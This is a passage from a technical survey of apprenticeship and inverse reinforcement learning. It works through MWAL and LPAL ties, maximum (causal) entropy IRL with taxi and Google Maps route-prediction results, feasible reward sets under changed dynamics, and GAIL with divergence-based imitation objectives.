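| "Fast" | Fast | 1.1 | 10 | 8.25 | 8.84 | 9.83 |
| "Avoid" | Slow | 0 | 10 | 6.32 | 7.26 | 8.76 |
| "Road" | Slow | 1.1 | 0 | 7.49 | 8.12 | 9.74 |

Both algorithms beat all three experts on average, but LPAL's improvement was only about a quarter to two fifths of MWAL's. When all the weight was on the expert's best feature, both apprentices performed exactly as well as the expert.

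(The scale of these values is puzzling. The highest possible basis values are 10 for speed and 5 for each of the others, so uniformly random weights that add up to 1 would give an average of at most 6.67. The weights in this test must have had a larger total. If each was drawn separately between 0 and 1, the highest possible average is 10, and MWAL came close to it with two of the experts. The ranking of the algorithms doesn't depend on the scale.)

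MWAL and LPAL have the same theoretical guarantees, so the guarantees can't explain the difference. Syed and colleagues attribute it to LPAL not choosing well among policies when several are better than the expert, which they call a failure to break ties.

The design of the experts makes such ties likely. No policy can beat the "Fast" expert on speed, so the smallest advantage is at most 0, and v* is 0. Any policy that matches the expert's speed and does no worse on the other two features achieves v*, whether it still hits cars constantly or never hits one. LPAL may return any of these policies.

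A small change to the two-state example gives the same kind of tie. Suppose the first feature is 0 when the agent stays in B and 1 otherwise, and the second is 1 only when the agent goes. An expert who always stays in A has basis values of 10 and 0. A policy that always goes has 10 and 10, which is better, but both policies have a smallest advantage of 0, so LPAL could return either one.

In every round, MWAL would choose the policy of always going. Its weights start positive and stay positive, because each update multiplies them by a power of β. A policy that could improve on one feature without losing on the others is not optimal for positive weights, so MWAL's planner would not choose it. This also explains why the car that learned without an expert drove at medium speed instead of slowly, and it fits an earlier result from Syed and Schapire, in which MWAL learned from a fast expert who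 was indifferent to collisions. MWAL kept the expert's speed and reduced collisions from 1.1 to 0.5 per second, although v* was 0.

This suggests a simple repair for LPAL. A second linear program can hold B at its maximum and maximise the sum of the basis values. In the example, this would select the policy of always going. Syed and colleagues instead suggest that research on robust strategies in games could lead to improvements. They also suspect that a stronger guarantee for MWAL can be proved.

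They recommend LPAL when there are many states or features, and MWAL when the expert may be far from optimal. The advice about MWAL is based on three artificial experts in one simulator, but the ties are a good reason to expect the same result elsewhere.

### Less pessimistic objectives

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, argue that preparing for the worst possible reward, as the game does, can make a learner too cautious. Their method, BROIL, samples rewards that are plausible given the demonstrations, then maximises a weighted average of the policy's mean performance over all the samples and its mean performance over the worst few per cent. The user chooses the weights. Performance can be measured as value or as advantage over the expert, and in both cases the problem is still a linear program with the Bellman flow constraints.

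Brown and colleagues compared BROIL with LPAL on a small grid of red and white cells, using one demonstration that stayed on white. LPAL avoided the red cells, but it also tried to match the demonstration's feature counts, so it moved quite randomly and didn't always reach the exit quickly. BROIL did better on average and in the worst cases. However, they built the grid to show BROIL's benefits and scored the policies on the same sampled rewards that BROIL had optimised.

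BROIL's linear program requires known transition probabilities and a finite list of states. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) keeps the same objective but improves the policy by gradient steps, which can handle continuous states and unknown dynamics.

A learner can also improve on the expert by starting from a rough guess at the reward. Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, use costs instead of rewards and add a penalty for moving away from the guess. In one test, a shop could hold up to 15 units of stock. The expert kept too little because it acted as if storing a unit cost 8, when the true cost was 0.5. With a guess of 2, the learned policy was optimal except at the five highest stock levels.

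In another test, Junca and Leiva used the true cost as the guess, and the learner beat the expert at every penalty strength they tried. This setting is favourable, but it shows that the improvement depends on the guess supplying information that the demonstrations lack, as the known signs do in the game. How strong the penalty should be is still an open question.

### Large and unknown MDPs

LPAL needs the transition probabilities. It also has an unknown for every state-action pair, so it soon becomes too large to solve. Kamoutsi, Banjac and Lygeros (2021), in *Efficient Performance Bounds for Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations*, turn the program into a min-max problem. One side adjusts the occupancies, and the other adjusts the feature weights and state values that penalise violations of the flow constraints. To keep the problem small, they build the occupancies and state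 values from a limited number of given functions. The method learns from a simulator that returns a random next state for any chosen state and action.

The number of simulator calls in their bound depends on the number of building blocks for the occupancies, not on the number of states. They note that choosing good building blocks for occupancies is difficult, and the learner can fall short of the best policy if the blocks represent the occupancies or state values badly. Kamoutsi and colleagues' paper on stochastic convex optimization contains another of their convex programs, which scales in a similar way but minimises the sum of the absolute gaps in basis values, so it aims to match the expert.

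The method in *Proximal Point Imitation Learning* (Viano, Kamoutsi and colleagues, 2022) does not need the simulator. It learns by acting in the environment, and a variant uses only the demonstrations. The same program covers both matching and the max-min objective, depending on which weights it allows.

The guarantee for the version that acts in the environment applies to linear MDPs, in which the transition probabilities are weighted sums of known features. It also assumes that every policy the algorithm tries explores those features well. The number of environment steps needed to reach error ε grows as 1/ε⁵, so halving the error takes 32 times as many steps.

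*Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Moulin, Neu and Viano, 2025) deals with exploration directly. Its algorithm encourages the learner to try uncertain actions by adding a bonus for them and planning as if the least familiar ones might lead to an artificial "heaven" state with the highest possible reward. For ordinary reinforcement learning in linear MDPs, the number of steps needed then grows only as 1/ε². The paper also extends the method to imitation.

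By contrast, the method Syed and Schapire sketched in 2007 for unknown transitions estimates transition probabilities from the demonstrations and sends every state-action pair the expert rarely visited to a "dead state". This keeps the learner close to what the expert did and leaves it less room to find something better.

The smallest advantage over the expert is a concave function of the occupancy measure, because it is the minimum of several linear functions. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) studies how to maximise such concave functions when the transitions are unknown. Some earlier methods had to assume that a chosen family of functions could approximate the occupancy measure of every policy encountered. This paper instead makes an assumption about the transition model, which lets the flow constraints describe every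 policy's occupancy measure compactly.

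## If many policies and rewards fit the expert, which should be chosen?

More than one policy usually matches the expert's basis values, and many rewards, including one that is zero everywhere, make the expert optimal. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) described both problems in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and objected that matching feature counts included no method for resolving them.

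If we only want to get as much reward as the expert in the same environment, it doesn't matter that many policies and rewards fit the expert, because every matching policy has the same value. The choice of policy matters when we want to predict what the expert will do next, and the choice of reward matters when the environment changes.

### The least committed match

Ziebart and colleagues choose among matching policies with the principle of maximum entropy. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is, so they pick the most spread-out distribution that agrees with the data. Any other choice would favour some paths without support from the data. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a second justification. If an adversary can choose the true distribution from all those that fit the data, the maximum entropy distribution has the smallest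 expected prediction error, measured by log loss.

Suppose for now that actions have certain outcomes. Let ζ be a path, meaning one complete run, and let f(ζ) be its feature counts, the undiscounted total of each feature along the path. If f_E is the expert's average, we choose the path probabilities P(ζ) to maximise

−Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ), subject to Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) = f_E and Σ P(ζ) = 1

To solve this, we introduce a multiplier θᵢ for each feature and another, λ, for the total probability. Setting the derivative with respect to P(ζ) to zero gives

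−log P(ζ) − 1 + θ·f(ζ) + λ = 0

and therefore

P(ζ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ)

where Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·f(ζ)) over all paths. The multipliers act as reward weights, since θ·f(ζ) is the total reward of the path. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely.

We still have to find the weights. The average log-probability of the demonstrations is

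L(θ) = θ·f_E − log Z(θ)

The derivative of log Z(θ) with respect to θᵢ is the average of feature i over the model's own paths, so

gradient of L = f_E − Σ P(ζ) f(ζ)

The gradient is the expert's feature counts minus the learner's. We add a multiple of this difference to the current reward weights, whereas Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm uses a similar difference as the weights themselves. Every local maximum of L is a global maximum, so small enough steps lead to the best weights, where the gradient is zero and the counts match.

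### One gradient step

Suppose three routes lead from a driver's home to work, with one, two and three turns. The driver uses the first two equally often and never the third, averaging 1.5 turns. A driver who used the first route three-quarters of the time and the third the rest of the time would have the same average.

We start with a weight of 0 on turns. All three routes are then equally likely, and the model averages 2 turns. The gradient is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, so a step of size 1 changes the weight to −0.5. The second route is now exp(−0.5), or 0.61, times as likely as the first, and the third is exp(−1), or 0.37, times as likely as the first. Dividing 1, 0.61 and 0.37 by their total gives the second row of the table.

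| Weight on turns | One turn | Two turns | Three turns | Average turns | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 | −0.50 |
| −0.50 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 1.68 | −0.18 |
| −0.68 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 1.58 | −0.08 |
| −0.83 (limit) | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 1.50 | 0 |

The final model uses the three-turn route 12% of the time, although the driver never does. Turns are the only feature, so the model can't represent a dislike of that particular route. Maximum entropy gives the most cautious prediction for a given list of features, but that prediction is still poor if the features are poorly chosen.

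Real road networks have too many paths to list, so Ziebart and colleagues work backwards from the destination, computing for each state the sum of exp(reward) over all the paths that lead from it. These sums give the probability of each action. They then work forwards from the start to add up the expected visits to each state. Multiplying these visits by the features gives the learner's feature counts.

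### Random transitions

When actions have uncertain outcomes, part of a path's entropy comes from the environment. For example, if a driver can cross a river by a bridge or by a ferry that docks at random at one of four piers, and no feature distinguishes the crossings, there are five possible paths. Entropy over paths is greatest when all five are equally likely, so the driver would take the ferry 80% of the time just because its destination is unpredictable. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* calls this "bonus entropy" and warns that it draws policies towards the most random parts of the state space.

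Ziebart and colleagues' 2008 model avoids this error by multiplying each path's exp(reward) by its transition probabilities. They justify this approximation by assuming that randomness has a limited effect on behaviour. It is inaccurate when a choice's possible outcomes differ in value. Suppose the bridge is always worth 1, and the ferry is worth 0 or 2 with equal probability. The bridge has weight exp(1), or 2.72, and the ferry has the average of exp(0) and exp(2), or 4.19. The model predicts the ferry 61% of the time, although both crossings are worth 1 on average. It also gives the outcome worth 2 88% of the ferry's probability, as if the driver could choose it. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework* (2024) states the general problem that the best distribution over paths may not equal any policy multiplied by the given transition probabilities.

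Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, replaced path entropy with causal entropy. For an MDP, this is the sum over time of the entropy of the agent's choice given the current state. It leaves out the entropy of the transitions, and each choice depends only on what the agent knows at that moment. The solution, written here with discounting, satisfies

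Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

These are the soft Bellman equations. The ordinary Bellman equations differ only in that V(s) is the largest Q(s, a). The first equation averages over outcomes before the second takes exponentials, so the bridge and the ferry are both worth 1 and the driver chooses each half the time. If every transition is certain, maximum causal entropy is identical to the 2008 model, as *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes. The adversarial method in the next section also starts from causal entropy.

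### Predicting taxi routes

Ziebart and colleagues tested the 2008 model on the routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The drivers covered more than 100,000 miles in over 3,000 hours of driving across 12 weeks. The researchers represented the road network as a deterministic MDP with over 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 transitions at junctions as actions. They divided the recordings into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% that were too short, too noisy or too full of loops. They trained the model on a fifth of the remaining trips and tested it on the other 7,403.

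Each route had 22 feature counts, which covered its miles on each type of road, at each speed and with each number of lanes, and its turns of each kind. All the trips shared one set of weights, even though every destination defined a slightly different MDP. Each method was given the start and destination of a test trip and predicted the driver's route.

| Method | Distance shared with the real route | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log-probability |
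|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action-based model | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based model, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

Maximum entropy was significantly better than every rival on each measure. Its lead in route matching over the best action-based version was small, at 1 and 2 percentage points. The gap in log-probability means that it typically gave a real route almost three times the probability that the action-based model did. (The paper describes the trips used for this last measure as training data in one place and as withheld data in another.)

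The action-based model bases the probability of each turn at a junction on the best route available after it. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the model's weakness with an example of three equally good routes, two of which begin with the same turn. The model splits the probability equally between the two possible first turns, so the route with its own first turn gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. Maximum entropy gives each route a third. The action-based model's predictions also change if the driver makes the same trip in reverse, because the routes then branch in different places.

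The test measures how well a model predicts drivers, and a good prediction doesn't prove the weights are the drivers' real preferences. Training used only a class of reasonably good paths, which made it faster and excluded most loops.

### Routes in Google Maps

In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) applied the same family of methods to a road network with 200 million states. They trained on 110 million routes from people using navigation and validated on 10 million more. Their largest reward had 360 million parameters, and training the final worldwide model took 1.4 GPU-years. They counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the whole route.

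For driving worldwide, accuracy rose to 49.6%, from 42.8% for a baseline that used predicted travel times and hand-tuned penalties. Barnes and colleagues report this as a relative improvement of 15.9%. For mopeds and scooters, tested only in a smaller set of cities, the improvement was 24.1%. Since the recordings came from active navigation, the app's own suggestions probably influenced some of the routes.

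One study compared several methods on driving in nine metropolitan areas. The richer reward in the table combines a neural network with a separate parameter for every road segment.

| Method | Linear reward | Richer reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin (LEARCH) | 42.4% | 46.8% |
| Action-based (Bayesian IRL) | 45.2% | 49.9% |
| Maximum entropy | 45.2% | 50.1% |
| Receding horizon (RHIP) | 45.5% | 50.3% |

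The form of the reward made much more difference than the choice between the last three methods. Some of the separate parameters corrected errors in the map. In Nottingham, for example, the data wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that never closes, and the model learned a large positive reward for that segment. This reward improves the predicted routes but does not reflect a preference among drivers for passing gates.

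RHIP, the method developed by Barnes and colleagues, uses a maximum entropy policy for a fixed number of steps and then assumes that the driver follows the single best route. Ten steps gave the best accuracy and trained 70% faster than full maximum entropy. They suggest that people may consider many routes nearby but only approximate what comes later. Full maximum entropy also had trouble converging when road costs were close to zero, because the sum over all paths includes paths with loops and can be infinite if the cost of looping is too low.

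The system learns a reward rather than a policy because every trip has its own destination. A table of driving choices would need an entry for each combination of destination, road segment and turn. With a reward, the system stores one number for each turn and uses an ordinary route-search algorithm to find the best path to any destination.

### The rewards that fit

The feasible reward set contains every reward under which the expert is optimal. If x_E is the expert's occupancy measure, R belongs to the set when

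Σ R(s, a) [x_E(s, a) − x(s, a)] ≥ 0, for every x that satisfies the Bellman flow constraints

It is enough to check the corners of the occupancy polytope. Suppose the expert in the two-state example always stays in A. With γ = 0.9, the other two corners give

10 R(A, stay) ≥ R(A, go) + 9 R(B, stay)

10 R(A, stay) ≥ 5.26 R(A, go) + 4.74 R(B, go)

A reward of 0 everywhere satisfies both inequalities. So do a reward of 1 everywhere, a reward of 1 for being in A, and a reward of 1 for choosing "stay" wherever the agent is. More recordings of the same expert can't rule any of these out.

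Maximum causal entropy excludes a constant reward here, since that would make both actions equally likely. But if each state-action pair can have its own reward, a large ambiguity remains. Taking the logarithm of the policy in the soft Bellman equations and rearranging gives

R(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

For any choice of V(s), this formula gives a reward that explains the policy perfectly. An MDP with 1,000 states therefore leaves 1,000 numbers undetermined. These numbers don't affect which policy is best in the original environment, because the terms in V cancel over a whole run, except for V at the start. If the transition probabilities change, the terms no longer cancel, and the fitted rewards can lead to different policies.

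### When the environment changes

Suppose a fault swaps the two controls in the example, so that "stay" moves the agent and "go" leaves it where it is. A copy of the expert's policy keeps choosing "stay" in A, which now takes the agent to B. The expert's occupancy measure is no longer achievable, because the agent can't make ten discounted visits to (A, stay) if each visit ends with a move to B.

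After the fault, a planner can use a reward to work out a new policy, but two rewards that fitted the expert equally well before the fault lead to different policies. If the reward is for being in A, the planner chooses "go" at every step and the agent remains in A, earning 10. If the reward is for choosing "stay", the planner chooses "stay" at every step and the agent alternates between A and B, which earns only 5.26 under the first reward.

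In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) sort existing responses to this problem into three groups. Some methods pick any feasible reward, with no assurance that it is the right one. Others plan for the worst feasible reward, which can be too cautious and hard to compute. The third group averages over the feasible rewards, the approach Lazzati and Metelli favour when nothing else is known.

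A policy's value is linear in the reward, so its average value over many rewards equals its value under their average, or centroid. We therefore need to plan only once, using the centroid. But the feasible set is unbounded, so we must first decide which part of it to average. A common choice is to give equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this makes some expert policies more likely than others before anyone has seen a demonstration. They instead limit the values and action advantages that a reward can produce, in a way that treats all deterministic policies equally.

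For an optimal, deterministic expert, the rescaled centroid is then 1 for the expert's action and 0 for every other action in each state the expert visits. In states missing from the data, the estimation algorithm gives every action a reward of 1 divided by the number of actions. For a maximum causal entropy expert who reaches every state, the centroid is log π(a | s), which is the formula above with every V(s) set to 0. Neither calculation requires the transition probabilities.

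In the example with the swapped controls, the centroid gives 1 for (A, stay), 0 for (A, go) and 1/2 for both actions in B. The best policy chooses "stay" in A, which moves the agent to B, then returns to A and repeats. This policy's occupancy measure is also the closest to the expert's by the sum of absolute differences, so planning with the average reward and copying the occupancy measure give the same behaviour here.

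Lazzati and Metelli found much the same in simulation. They used a 10 by 10 grid with four movement actions and one for standing still, and the new environment reversed the directions of movement. Their deterministic expert moved right for a few steps and stopped. They compared the centroid's policy with the policy whose occupancy measure in the new grid came closest to the expert's in the old one. The two policies were quite similar, and both favoured the expert's actions in the states the expert had visited. The closest-occupancy policy gave more weight to the states the expert visited most, while the centroid's policy weighted all the visited states equally. Simulations with a randomising expert gave similar results.

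In these small examples, the researchers knew the expert's policy exactly and did not score either method against a true reward. Still, the examples suggest that a reward transfers little better than a copied occupancy measure does unless we know something else about the reward. If the expert moved right to reach a particular cell, for instance, repeating that action would be a mistake once the arrows were reversed.

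Known features can supply the missing information. Suppose we know that the reward in the two-state example depends only on whether the agent is in A or B. An expert who always stays in A is then optimal exactly when A's weight is at least as large as B's. After the controls are swapped, every feasible reward with unequal weights still gives the right policy, which is to choose "go" and remain in A. Planning for the new environment also requires its transition probabilities, which the old demonstrations don't provide.

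### Why matching doesn't reveal the reward

Some methods calculate a reward by estimating Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and then following the policy, and subtracting the discounted value of the next state. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, argue that calculating the reward this way is not valid after occupancy matching, because the estimated Q need not satisfy the Bellman equation in every state.

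They prove that the difference between the expert's and the learner's expected rewards, starting from the same state and action, equals an average of Bellman errors. A Bellman error is the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation at one state-action pair, here with the expert choosing the next action. Each error is weighted by how often the expert visits that pair. Matching makes the average 0, but a positive error in one state can cancel a negative error in another.

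This problem does not arise in a finite MDP if the two occupancy measures are equal. The policies then take the same actions in every state the expert visits, so every error there is 0. The result matters when the match is approximate or when only the expected rewards are equal, which can happen when two different policies have equal basis values.

Kang and colleagues instead find Q by predicting the expert's actions while penalising Bellman errors. They also assume that the reward of one "anchor" action is known in each state. This assumption determines the free numbers V(s) and the reward in every state the expert reaches.

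Their test on a standard bus-engine replacement problem shows why that last condition matters. The true reward for continuing to run an engine falls from −1 at the lowest mileage level to −10 at the highest. With 50 recorded trajectories, their neural network estimated −1.07 at the lowest level. At the highest level, where the data contained no example of a bus that kept running, it estimated −13.68. Two methods that knew the transition probabilities and the correct linear form of the reward estimated about −9.6 for the highest level. With 1,000 trajectories, the network's estimate for that level improved to −9.36.

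### Imperfect demonstrators

The feasible set defined above requires an optimal expert. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this requirement by giving each demonstrator k an allowance εₖ. A reward is feasible for demonstrator k if no policy outperforms the demonstrator by more than εₖ under that reward. The joint feasible set contains the rewards that are feasible for every demonstrator. The conditions are linear, so a linear program can search the set.

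Adding a demonstrator can only shrink the set of rewards or leave it unchanged. If the allowances are large enough to keep the rewards we want to recover, the set can become accurate when some mixture of the demonstrators is close to optimal and has a small average allowance. It can also become accurate without a near-optimal demonstrator, if the demonstrators together rule out every badly wrong reward.

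Kim and colleagues tested the second case on a 20 by 20 grid with 20 portals. Each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal and otherwise took the best route without portals. Under the learned reward, the truly optimal policy fell short of the best policy by 0.389 with one demonstrator and by 0.043 with 20. For a maximum entropy baseline, which fitted one reward to all the data, the shortfall barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550.

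A constant reward has a shortfall of 0 on this measure because every policy is optimal under it. Constant rewards also remain in the feasible set, so Kim and colleagues need another rule to exclude them. They choose the feasible reward that puts the demonstrators furthest ahead of a baseline policy assumed to be bad.

Their second experiment used a measure on which a constant reward does poorly. They trained a small language model to judge answers to arithmetic problems that required up to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five demonstrators could use only one tool correctly. The learned model preferred the optimal answer to a nearly correct one 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% with all five. The maximum entropy baseline averaged 32.3%, below the 50% expected from a constant reward.

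The method depends on the size of the allowances, because allowances that are too small exclude the true reward and ones that are too large exclude few rewards. When nobody knows how good the demonstrators are, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with large allowances and reducing them while checking performance on separate data.

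## How is matching done when there are too many states to list?

The state of a simulated humanoid consists of the positions and velocities of its joints. These are continuous, so a table can't hold the occupancy measure. A language model has too many possible texts to list. In such problems we can't write out the flow constraints or solve an MDP exactly in every round, but we can run a policy and sample the states and actions it visits.

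Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, found a way to match an expert using only such samples. They began by asking which policy results from inferring a reward from an expert and then training on that reward.

### Inferring a reward and then optimising it

Ho and Ermon let the reward r be any function of state and action. So much freedom invites overfitting, so they subtract a penalty ψ(r), called the regulariser, which can be any convex function. They work with costs, but in terms of rewards the IRL step chooses r to maximise

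Σ r(s, a) x_E(s, a) − max over π of [ Σ r(s, a) x(s, a) + H(π) ] − ψ(r)

Here x_E is the expert's occupancy measure, x is the occupancy measure of π, and H(π) is the causal entropy from the previous section, with discounting. Apart from the penalty, the expression is the expert's expected return minus the highest score any policy can reach, where a policy's score is its expected return plus a bonus for randomness. The reinforcement learning step finds the policy that maximises the bracketed term for the chosen reward.

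To combine the two steps, we first write the entropy in terms of visits. Causal entropy is the discounted total of −log π(a | s), and dividing occupancies gives π, so

H(x) = −Σ x(s, a) log [ x(s, a) / Σₐ′ x(s, a′) ]

Ho and Ermon prove that this function is strictly concave, which means the entropy of the average of two different occupancy measures is always greater than the average of their entropies.

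Subtracting a maximum is the same as adding the minimum of the negative, so the IRL step solves

max over r of min over x of L(x, r), where L(x, r) = Σ r(s, a) [x_E(s, a) − x(s, a)] − H(x) − ψ(r)

and x ranges over the polytope of occupancy measures. L is convex in x and concave in r, so a minimax theorem lets us swap the maximum and the minimum, as in Syed and Schapire's game. After the swap, the problem is

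min over x of { −H(x) + max over r of [ Σ r(s, a) (x_E(s, a) − x(s, a)) − ψ(r) ] }

The inner maximum depends on x only through the gap x_E − x. It is the convex conjugate of ψ, written ψ*, so the whole problem becomes

minimise ψ*(x_E − x) − H(x)

To check that the reinforcement learning step finds this x, let r̃ be the reward from the IRL step. Because both orders give the same value, the x that solves the swapped problem also minimises L(x, r̃). The reinforcement learning step minimises L(x, r̃) too, and L has only one minimiser because it is strictly convex in x, so the two solutions are the same.

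Inferring a reward this way and then optimising it produces a policy whose visits are close to the expert's, with some preference for randomness. The regulariser determines what "close" means. Ho and Ermon describe IRL as the dual of an occupancy-matching problem, in which the rewards act as Lagrange multipliers on the differences between the learner's visits and the expert's. If we only want the policy, we can minimise the distance directly without fully learning a reward.

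### Three choices of regulariser

With no regulariser, ψ is 0 and the inner maximum is infinite unless x equals x_E, so the learner has to match every visit. Suppose the expert in the two-state example stays with probability 0.9 in both A and B. The IRL step can return a reward of log 9, or about 2.2, for staying and 0 for going. The soft Bellman equations then make staying nine times as likely as going, which reproduces the expert. (The theorem assumes that the IRL step has a solution. For an expert who always stays, it has none, because any finite reward leaves some probability of going.)

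Exact matching is of little use when the expert's occupancies are estimated from samples. In a large environment, the demonstrations miss almost every state-action pair, so most estimated occupancies are 0. To match them exactly, the learner would have to avoid all those pairs only because there is too little data.

Suppose instead that ψ is 0 for weighted sums of the k features and infinite for all other rewards. The inner maximum then runs only over the weights:

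max over w of Σ wᵢ [Vⁱ(π_E) − Vⁱ(π)]

If the weights are unlimited, the maximum is infinite unless every basis value matches. The entropy term then selects the most random of the matching policies, which is the maximum causal entropy solution. Under the earlier limits on the weights, the maximum is either the Euclidean distance that Abbeel and Ng's algorithm reduces or the largest shortfall that MWAL and LPAL minimise. These older algorithms therefore belong to the same family, but they allow different rewards and leave out the entropy term.

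Ho, Gupta and Ermon had already applied both limited versions to neural network policies with hundreds of inputs. They alternated between computing the worst-case weights from samples and making a small update to the policy. The guarantee still depended on someone choosing features that could express the expert's reward.

Ho and Ermon's third regulariser allows any positive reward and charges

ψ(r) = Σ x_E(s, a) [ r(s, a) − log(1 − exp(−r(s, a))) ]

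This is an average over the expert's visits, so we can estimate it from demonstrations. When we substitute it into ψ*, the terms r(s, a) x_E(s, a) cancel, leaving

max over r of Σ [ x_E(s, a) log(1 − exp(−r(s, a))) − x(s, a) r(s, a) ]

Now let D(s, a) = 1 − exp(−r(s, a)), which lies between 0 and 1. The reward is then −log(1 − D(s, a)), and the problem becomes

max over D of Σ [ x_E(s, a) log D(s, a) + x(s, a) log(1 − D(s, a)) ]

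This is the usual objective for training a discriminator, a classifier that estimates the probability D that a state-action pair came from the expert rather than the learner. (Ho and Ermon define D as the probability that it came from the learner.) The best possible discriminator is D = x_E/(x_E + x). With this D, the objective equals, apart from a constant, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, which is 0 only when they are equal. The learner can therefore aim to match the expert's whole occupancy measure without anyone listing features.

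### Generative adversarial imitation learning

The resulting method, GAIL, trains a policy network and a discriminator network together. Each round has three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the state-action pairs it visits.
2. Adjust the discriminator so that it separates these pairs from the expert's slightly better.
3. Improve the policy with a small reinforcement learning step, using −log(1 − D) as the reward.

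The design follows generative adversarial networks, in which one network generates images and another learns to distinguish them from real ones. The samples give only a noisy estimate of the best direction in which to change the policy, so the policy step uses trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits the size of each change.

Suppose the expert in the two-state example always stays in A, while the learner stays there with probability 10/11 and remains in B once it arrives. The expert makes 10 discounted visits to (A, stay) and the learner makes 5, so the best discriminator has D = 10/15 for that pair. The learner's reward is log 3, about 1.10, for that pair and 0 for every other pair it visits, so it improves by staying in A more often. As it does, D for (A, stay) falls towards 1/2 and the reward towards log 2.

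Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid run. They trained the experts with TRPO on the true rewards, then gave the learners small numbers of recordings of about 50 steps each. On the more complex tasks, GAIL almost always earned at least 70% of the expert's score, on a scale where random actions earn 0. On the humanoid, it matched the expert with every amount of data they tried, while behaviour cloning never passed 60%.

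The feature-based methods of Ho, Gupta and Ermon did well on the three classic, low-dimensional tasks, but did worse than random actions on Ant, a four-legged robot. Behaviour cloning needed less data than GAIL only on Reacher, which was also the only task where Ho and Ermon used the entropy term.

GAIL reduced the number of demonstrations needed, but it still took about as many steps in the environment as TRPO had needed to train the experts from the true reward. Sen and Bhatnagar (2025), in *Enabling Off-Policy Imitation Learning with Deep Actor-Critic Stabilization*, attribute much of this high step count to TRPO discarding its samples after a single update. They suggest storing and reusing old transitions to reduce the practice needed, which matters for a physical robot because it wears out as it practises.

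### Why the distance matters

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is one of many f-divergences, which compare two distributions through the ratio of their probabilities at each point. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) expresses several imitation methods in this form. Behaviour cloning minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the expert's action probabilities to the learner's, averaged over the expert's states, so it heavily penalises a learner for giving little probability to actions the expert takes. AIRL, another adversarial method, uses KL in the opposite direction and compares whole occupancy measures, so it penalises the learner for doing things the expert rarely does. If an expert passes obstacles on the left and right equally often, a learner with a limited policy may spread its actions across both sides under behaviour cloning's objective,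 but tends to settle on one side under AIRL's.

We can use the same discriminator for several divergences by changing the reward formula, as *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) describes.

| Method | Distance between occupancies | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL | Jensen–Shannon | −log(1 − D) |
| AIRL | KL from learner to expert | log D − log(1 − D) |
| "GAIL-heuristic" | An f-divergence without a name | log D |

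In a task that can end early, GAIL's reward favours continuing, whatever the expert did, because it is never negative, whereas a reward of log D favours stopping because it is never positive.

The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) explains that all f-divergences work poorly when the learner's and expert's occupancy measures hardly overlap. Early in training, the learner often visits states the expert never visited. A good discriminator can then tell the two apart almost perfectly, so its output gives the policy almost no indication of which changes would help.

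If the expert in the two-state example always stays in A, neither a learner that always goes nor one that goes to B and stays there has any state-action pairs in common with the expert. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is therefore at its maximum for both learners, although the first spends more than half its discounted time in A and the second only a tenth.

Optimal transport measures how much work it takes to turn one distribution into another, like moving sand between piles. We have to choose a ground cost, which sets how much work it takes to move a unit of probability from one state-action pair to another. In the example, let a difference in state count as 1 and a difference in action as 0. With occupancies rescaled to add up to 1, the learner that always goes is 0.47 from the expert, and the one that stays in B is 0.9 away. If a difference in action also counts as 1, the distances become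 1.47 and 1.0, and the ranking reverses. Zhu and colleagues stress that the ground cost is a modelling choice. Like a list of features, it reflects someone's judgement about which differences matter.

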